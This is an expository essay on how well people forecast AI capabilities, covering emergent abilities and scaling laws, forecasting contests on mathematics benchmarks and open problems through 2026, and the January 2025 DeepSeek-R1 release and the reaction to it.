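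Researchers began with the log-probability that models gave to the correct answer, which is the measure closest to what scaling laws describe. On a difficult science test, it correlated strongly with computation (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they compared the probability of the correct answer with those of the wrong options, and it fell again when they converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks.

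Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 5 percent, and a larger model gives them 20 and 25 percent. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability but gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change. Switching to the Brier score, a more gradual measure, did not solve this problem, because a gradual measure can remove a jump from a graph without making the result easier to forecast.

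### Forecasting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which every available model still performs at chance. When they briefly trained a weak model on examples of the task, it began to succeed at an earlier stage than it would have with a prompt alone, and more examples moved this threshold earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve to the relationship between the threshold and the number of examples, then extrapolated it to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This let them predict the loss at which a model without the extra training would acquire the ability.

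They tested the method on open models whose later history was already known. Using only versions with 3 billion parameters, they predicted when versions with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed. All four predictions were accurate, but they did not reach far ahead:

| Test | How much more computation the prediction covered |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
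| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

OpenAI used about 13 times as much computation to train the largest version of GPT-3 as the second largest. A developer could not have used this method on the smaller version to predict what the larger one could do, because the gap is too wide. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a hard programming test that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always failed. They forecast that models in this family would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no LLaMA 2 model that large existed to test this. They note that OpenAI's forecasts for HumanEval reached 1,000 times ahead in computation, though for problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

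### The role of chance

Training a model starts from random parameter values, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of different seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between.

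The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trains one model of each size sees only one result per size, so a run of failures followed by a success looks like a sudden threshold. With other random seeds, the same sizes can show steady improvement. There was also a real threshold, a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most models did.

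Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took an open model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most versions could not answer in the right format. With 10 percent, they split into two groups, and with more than 20 percent, all performed around or above guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured the loss instead of the number of correct answers, so it was not caused by scoring answers only as right or wrong.

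*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a possible mechanism for emergent capabilities in models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random seeds. A skill appeared abruptly during training when the model learned a particular attention pattern, a rule for which earlier words to use. The timing varied from seed to seed.

These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones learned more reliably in both of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But if the result carries over to the largest models, it limits what any forecast can achieve. A company that trains one very expensive model might know that models of this size acquire some skill half the time, but it would still have to train its own to find out whether it did.

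### Where prediction stood in late 2026

Forecasts of overall scores on familiar tests have become good. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular tests can be predicted directly from the amount of computation used in pre-training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the progress of other models. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. It uses a model's accuracy from earlier in training, so it is better suited to monitoring a training run under way than to deciding whether to start one.

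Performance on individual tasks remains difficult to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that when an ability emerges, the part of the curve researchers can see follows a different rule from the part they want to predict, so even a careful fit to the first part won't predict the second.

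Some of the difficulty in predicting abilities comes from poor experiments. Lourie and colleagues trained very small models and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples changes the parameters. They found an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but couldn't see one when they tried only 4. They also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. This finding helps researchers compare two designs, but it doesn't let them predict what abilities a model will have at a new, lower loss.

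The newest approach is to give weak models hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) measures how models perform with hints of different strengths, and predicts test scores better than methods that ignore hints. A model that fails a problem may solve it when given half the solution, which shows that it is getting closer. For a long task such as a cyberattack, testers could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish. So far the forecasts have used only a few families of open models, and the ranking experiments used questions that models answer in a single reply. Longer tests are expensive. One attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000 for each leading model.

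Most of this work concerns pre-training, although much recent progress has come from post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training often brings out abilities a model already had in latent form, so models with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly. A forecast based only on computation would miss these differences. The DeepMind paper similarly notes that improving the software around a model could produce a larger jump than the pre-training curve suggests. It adds that a laboratory chooses when to introduce such improvements, so the laboratory at least knows when to test again.

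### An unforecast ability is not yet a strategic surprise

Developers of language models knew exactly how large their next model would be and what its loss would be, but they could not predict which tasks it would be able to perform. AI had contributed nothing important to the research. This history considerably weakens the idea that developers see what is coming before anyone else, which is the main support for the claim that AI could surprise its developers only through recursive self-improvement.

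There is better evidence of what developers failed to forecast than of what they wrongly expected. One exception involves the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size that could read a sentence in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance with essentially the same kind of design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computation. The OpenAI researchers' explanation was mistaken, but they had offered it only as a possibility, so the example doesn't show that a plan failed.

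These abilities also didn't force anyone responsible to respond on a large scale, and no government policy had depended on computers failing to unscramble words. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a stronger candidate for strategic surprise. *Emergence* (2025) reports that it surprised AI researchers as well as the public, and that some people had thought such abilities were a decade away or impossible. But this is a recollection, unsupported by a written forecast from any decision maker. Forecasting contests provide much better evidence of what experts expected.

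A defender of the builders' version can therefore still argue that ordinary scaling produces only minor surprises, and that only a self-improving system could produce one large enough to overturn a government's plans. The experiments give little reason to expect such a limit. The way these abilities appeared did not depend on their being harmless, and Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that harmful ones might appear in the same way. Evidence on whether one has would have to come from later models, especially Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic found unplanned hacking skills in April 2026.

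## Forecasts of AI in mathematics, 2021 to 2026

People's expectations of AI are best documented in mathematics. Since 2021, forecasters have made numerical predictions of how well AI would do on mathematical tests, when it would win an Olympiad medal and when someone would solve the most famous open problems. Their forecasts were usually too cautious, sometimes by decades, though some were accurate and a few were too optimistic.

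### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, in June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had released. The best system at the time got 6.9 percent of the problems right, and he thought most people would get fewer than half.

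Steinhardt (2022) describes the contest in *AI forecasting one year in*. He recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, spread over the four years. Each forecaster assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. One such rule penalizes forecasters by the square of the error. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely then expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.25 for reporting 90 percent.

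The forecasters' median prediction for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7 percent. The actual score was 50.3 percent, far out in the tail of their distribution. They also predicted 57 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the best system scored about 68. But they overestimated progress on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference, so they did not underrate AI across the board.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google released it on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the forecasts would have looked much better, but they would still have been off by about three years, because the forecasters did not expect a score above 50 percent until 2025.

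Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may have made some of the ranges too narrow. Steinhardt had a partial check on this, because he had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had seen only about a one in four chance of a higher score by 2026.

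Machine learning researchers would probably have made worse forecasts. Steinhardt thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were surprisingly bold, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. At least one person told his group that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do. He had no written forecasts from these researchers, so this part of the evidence is only his impression.

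The errors were smaller a year later. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6 percent. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that this score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH score within their range but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt concluded that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and have an incentive to be right than when they talk casually.

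### The 2022 tournament

A larger exercise began the same year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and some of them "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on other questions. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI tests:

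| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best high school students. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians were shocked, and that few had expected such fast progress.

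A single outcome does not show that a 2.3 percent forecast was wrong, because events that unlikely sometimes happen, but four unlikely outcomes in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. The outcomes weren't independent, since one better model can raise every score at once, so the true figures are much less extreme. Even so, the superforecasters did clearly worse than the experts.

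The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and they expected companies to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did in 2024. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI.

Officials can use these probabilities to decide how much preparation is worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose that an AI able to win Olympiad gold by 2025 would have cost an unprepared agency $100 million. The agency should have spent at most $2.3 million to avoid that loss if it used the superforecasters' probability of 2.3%, and at most $8.6 million if it used the experts' 8.6%.

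### FrontierMath

By late 2024 the older tests were too easy to distinguish between the best models. The research organisation Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to create a harder test, FrontierMath, made up of unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Fields Medalist Terence Tao thought AI might not be able to solve the hardest problems for several years. The leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems when Epoch AI launched the test that November.

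In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 problems designed mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, each based on a few weeks of research. Epoch AI warned on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

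The two scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI had found more errors in the test than expected, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 originally had wrong answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the first version. The faulty problems could have lowered the early scores a little, but they explain very little of the rise from 5 percent to almost 98 percent.

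One large group of forecasters closely predicted AI's score on the original FrontierMath problems. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI capabilities at the end of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports an actual score of 40.7 percent. Most respondents were junior people in AI who expected very fast progress, and half of the group thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

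Even this group erred in both directions. They overestimated progress on a test of software repairs, predicting 88 percent when the best model reached 80.9. They underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills, predicting 62 percent when the result was 82. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Some people were even more optimistic about mathematics. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters, and the answer was no.

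### The problems solved in 2026

Test problems have known answers, unlike research problems, and many mathematicians who were impressed by the Olympiad results still doubted that AI would soon do original research. Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, repeatedly put his views on record. Willison (2025) quotes him in July 2025 asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answering "Obviously not". Litt added that some obstacles to AI doing mathematical research might soon be overcome, or might already have been.

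In March 2025 Litt also bet Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that builds training environments for AI, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025. Litt gave him odds of 3 to 1. Under the terms Besiroglu (2025) posted on the prediction market Manifold, the AI must work without detailed guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

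In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of Astra had solved ten open problems. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at the prices it charged for an existing model. On 6 October it released papers on 372 more problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

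One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, at 1/2, within the strip from 0 to 1. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Earlier mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. Astra proved that no zero lies beyond 7/8. Tim Santens, a mathematician who replied to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

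Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

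A list of famous problems is a crude measure of progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded in August that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that the value of AI's contribution was hard to measure. AI also still cannot solve many problems. Epoch AI's next test consists of 68 unsolved questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each within a fixed budget, according to Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Astra solved two in September.

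### What people had expected for 2026

In late November 2025, a year before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the median forecast on Metaculus was December 2059, 33 years too late. Only 21 people had answered, and probably few of them thought hard about the date. A related question, with 61 forecasters, asked when the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved. These are a small set of famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median forecast was September 2031, with a one in four chance of a solution before October 2028.

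Experts with more at stake in AI gave similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of over 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. The typical expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more. Those experts were closer to the truth, although their forecasts do not show that they expected this to happen in 2026.

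Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey of 421 people, made more detailed predictions in January 2026. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and about a 20 percent chance of writing a paper fit for a top journal by December. Several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. In August, Cotra decided that AI had achieved the second "in spirit", since it could do the mathematics but perhaps not explain it well enough to publish alone. She scored her predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that mathematics was clearly well ahead of them. Video and everyday logistics were roughly on track, though no AI was close to organising a wedding.

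Some forecasters were still cautious in April 2026, when the probability on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 35 percent. Five months later, Astra got almost everything right on the benchmark's hardest tier. In September, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody could predict where the field would be in even three months.

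### Why the forecasts were wrong

The largest forecasting errors occurred when a new method appeared between the forecast and the result. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters had only a few MATH results to work from, all poor and all from models that answered directly, without the step-by-step reasoning that later improved scores so much. After Minerva scored much higher, Steinhardt and Metaculus predicted the next year's score well.

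FrontierMath followed the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent around the time of the survey. It was one of the first reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can often check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. The organisers added o3's result to the survey, and the median forecast for the following December was almost exactly right.

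The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are a partial exception. Their first predictions did not account for Minerva, and they gave only a 5 percent chance of a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024. They raised their predictions later that year, but not by enough. They probably underrated how quickly people improve on a first success. A commenter on Steinhardt's first results pointed out that the best score on another language test had risen from 7 to 49 percent within a year of the test's launch. Forecasters could have collected many such cases and treated a jump as a normal possibility.

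Spending contributed too, but nobody has measured by how much. Steinhardt thought the 2023 gain on MMLU came mainly from larger models with more training data, and admitted he had forgotten to allow for the extra data in his MATH forecast. The Chinese trade site Kuai Keji (2026), in *OpenAI's Strongest Ever*, reports that OpenAI pre-trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics chips. The people who underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half may also have underestimated what the companies could afford to train. The cost of running the finished model explains less, since Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing.

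OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without specifying how much each contributed. So nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 2026 results came from better methods and how much from a bigger budget.

### Whether AI helped to build the models

AI help can be ruled out as a significant cause of the June 2022 miss. Before Minerva, the best systems scored 7 percent on school competition problems, and human researchers chose Minerva's design and training data. The miss was also the largest error in Steinhardt's contest, so professional forecasters with money at stake could be badly wrong about AI even without self-improvement.

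Recursive self-improvement also seems to have played no part in the 2023 result, though this case is slightly less clear. OpenAI set the MATH record with GPT-4 after training it on model-generated solutions that reached the correct final answer, so in a loose sense a model had helped to train a model. But people designed the procedure, mainly to make the solutions easier to check line by line, and nothing suggests that it sped up the next round of research.

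Programmers at the leading companies were using AI every day by 2024 and 2025. This may have contributed to the Olympiad medals, but there is no public evidence that the contribution was large. A large contribution cannot be ruled out for 2026, because OpenAI's agents were by then doing some of the company's research.

Epoch AI's benchmark index gives an indirect reason to doubt that a general acceleration caused the surprise in mathematics. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, and in January 2026 Cotra expected its top score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, at the existing rate of about 15 points a year. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall and 170 in mathematics. The overall score is about what the old trend would predict for September. If AI had suddenly sped up all AI research, the overall score would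 probably be ahead of the trend too. This evidence is weak, since AI help might already have been sustaining the trend, and an average of test scores can hide large differences among them.

### Whose plans depended on it

None of these misses was a strategic surprise by itself. In 2022 no government or company had built an important plan on the assumption that AI would score 12.7 percent on MATH, and the actual result did not force anyone in authority to do anything expensive. The same is true of the 2025 Olympiad result, although it persuaded many mathematicians to start using the tools.

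The wave of 2026 comes closer to being a strategic surprise. It overturned what many mathematicians expected of their careers, and Santens thought mathematics would have to undergo "a massive transformation" as a research discipline. But a strategic surprise requires responsible decision makers and a major response, and the early reactions were mostly blog posts and statements. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The weaknesses that AI found in December had immediate consequences in cryptography, the part of mathematics where governments rely on certain problems staying hard.

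The size of a forecasting error is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A 33-year error about the Riemann hypothesis harmed no ministry, but being wrong by a few months about a hacking skill could leave one exposed.

There is also little evidence about whether the developers were surprised, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish forecasts that could be compared with the results. They did know some results before anyone else. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Part of what looked like sudden progress from outside was the result of delayed publication. A government with access to the companies' internal test results could have been warned months earlier.

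## DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

The forecasting errors in mathematics upset few official plans. DeepSeek's R1 had a much stronger effect on officials, although it was technically less impressive than the later proofs. The Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models, and DeepSeek published R1's weights so anyone could download and adapt it. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply and President Donald Trump called the release a wake-up call.

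Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in DeepSeek's own paper on R1, compared the two models:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

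R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming but scored lower on factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China.

### How DeepSeek kept the cost down

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them on each token. Its "mixture of experts" design divides much of the network into separate groups of parameters, called experts. For each token, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, as *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes. A model of the same size that used every parameter on every token would need roughly 18 times as much arithmetic.

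If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck while others sit idle. Developers usually discouraged this with a training penalty that could make the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead added an adjustment to each expert's score that goes down slightly when the expert is overloaded and up when it is underused.

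DeepSeek also fitted its software closely to its chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which avoided most of the delay. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which saved time and memory but lost some precision. They also compressed the record of earlier text that the model stores while answering.

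R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared them with the known solution or ran the code. Training then made the better answers more likely, using a score for each one:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 were right, as might happen on a harder question, it would score about +3.9. Older methods needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer was going. Comparing answers within a group made that model unnecessary.

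DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME over 10,400 training steps. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, further reinforcement learning and training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

### What the $6 million paid for

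The widely quoted training cost of about $6 million is for V3. DeepSeek published R1's additional cost in a later version of its paper. Both figures assume that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
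| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 report states that its figure of $5.576 million covers only the official training run, not earlier research or the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the design and the data. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a computing cluster. R1's figure likewise excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which ran on a different type of chip.

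DeepSeek's whole budget was probably far larger than the $6 million for one training run. Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that January, cites reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. Amodei heads Anthropic, a competitor, and could not confirm the number. If it is right, V3's training used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips. People who compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending were therefore comparing one training run with entire research budgets.

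### The reaction

On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell just under 17 percent. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street and more than double the previous record, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. By then, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors worried that cheaper models would need fewer chips, data centres and power stations.

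Trump spoke to House Republicans the same day. According to the Daily Wire, he said that "over the last couple of days, I've been reading about China" and about one company's cheaper method. He said nobody really knew whether the low cost was real, but it would be good news if it was, because American companies could do the same. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the administration "appears to have been blindsided". This was a journalist's impression, but Trump's own account suggests he had only just heard of a development DeepSeek had described publicly a month earlier.

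The policy response is harder to measure. In 2025, a House committee on competition with China published a report accusing DeepSeek of spying, stealing and getting around export controls, and Trump's AI Action Plan directed a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test leading Chinese models and publish the results. Two larger policies that often come up in the same discussions were not responses to R1. The first American controls on chip exports to China date from 2022, and Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, the week before the share price fell.

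### What researchers knew and officials did not

Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Chinese papers, patents and business activity had shown China's progress as it happened. Officials missed it because they had too little contact with the academics and engineers who followed that work. As in the 1973 war, the evidence was split between organisations, and the people with authority lacked the part they needed.

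They also blame a failure of imagination. Observers of China assumed that advanced AI required the most advanced chips, so they did not ask how engineers might manage with weaker ones. Programmers had known for decades how to tailor software to particular hardware but had largely stopped doing so because computing power kept getting cheaper.

The documents from 2024 support the claim that officials could have had warning. DeepSeek's V3 report appeared that December, and its introduction gives the training cost and describes performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also names the R1 series as the source of some of V3's training data. Most of the methods were older. DeepSeek had already used its version of the mixture of experts and its memory compression in an earlier model, V2, and in 2024 Chinese researchers had published the group comparison used in R1's training. OpenAI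 had previewed o1 in September, so people in the field knew that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model.

It is less certain that most researchers expected a model as good as R1. As evidence that they did, Langan Riekhof and Lin cite a discussion among Stanford faculty in February 2025, when the outcome was already known. Amodei wrote that V3 should have made people take notice in December and that "we certainly did", but this too is a recollection. A well-read engineer could have predicted R1 from the published record, but that record does not show how many did.

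There is a similar gap in the evidence about what officials believed. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the overturned assumption was that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, but they cite a Hoover Institution discussion from July 2025, about six months after R1's release. By contrast, the CIA gave its mistaken date for the Soviet bomb in a memorandum to the president a year before the 1949 test.

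The share price also moved surprisingly late. Investors had already had a month to react to V3's cost, and almost all of the money in the table above had gone into V3. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted more attention partly because users could see its reasoning, while o1's was hidden.

### The case that R1 was nothing unusual

Amodei's essay also gives the main argument that the shock was an overreaction. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of given ability, and Amodei guessed that the cost was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei judged V3 to be worse, by about as much as a twofold difference in training cost would explain. Together, the trend and the gap in ability imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Eight times DeepSeek's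 $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than expected on this basis only if those models had cost more than that.

He thought R1 was less of an achievement than V3 because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Companies had only recently begun spending on this kind of reinforcement learning, so a small amount of money still produced large gains, and several companies could catch up quickly. DeepSeek later reported that the R1 stages cost $294,000, which fits this explanation well.

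Amodei's factors of four and two are both guesses, and he had an interest in the answer because he was arguing for stricter export controls. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a partial check by applying standard formulas to V3's size and training data. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, so the company's account of its training run is believable. But they do not measure the finished model's quality, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek got unusual quality for its money.

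Investors seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because companies generally use efficiency gains to train better models on the same budget rather than to buy fewer chips. Nvidia's revenue then rose from about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 to $215.9 billion in the next.

Later government tests also made DeepSeek look less formidable. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test. One American model achieved similar results to DeepSeek's at a 35 percent lower cost on average. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as proof of American dominance. But the tests are weak evidence about DeepSeek's position in January, because they compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models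 with newer American ones such as GPT-5. The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January, so the company's influence had grown even though its models trailed in quality.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek's next major model about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. In January 2025, Amodei had estimated that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older. If CAISI's and Amodei's estimates are both roughly right, the gap stayed about the same over the following fifteen months. V4 was, however, cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

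### Whether an expected improvement can be a strategic surprise

A development can follow a technical trend and still overturn a government's plans. Someone who followed training costs could have predicted that a cheap model of V3's quality would appear around the end of 2024, without knowing who would make it. Much of the shock came from who did, as with Sputnik. Amodei accepted that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate such a saving, and called this "geopolitically significant".

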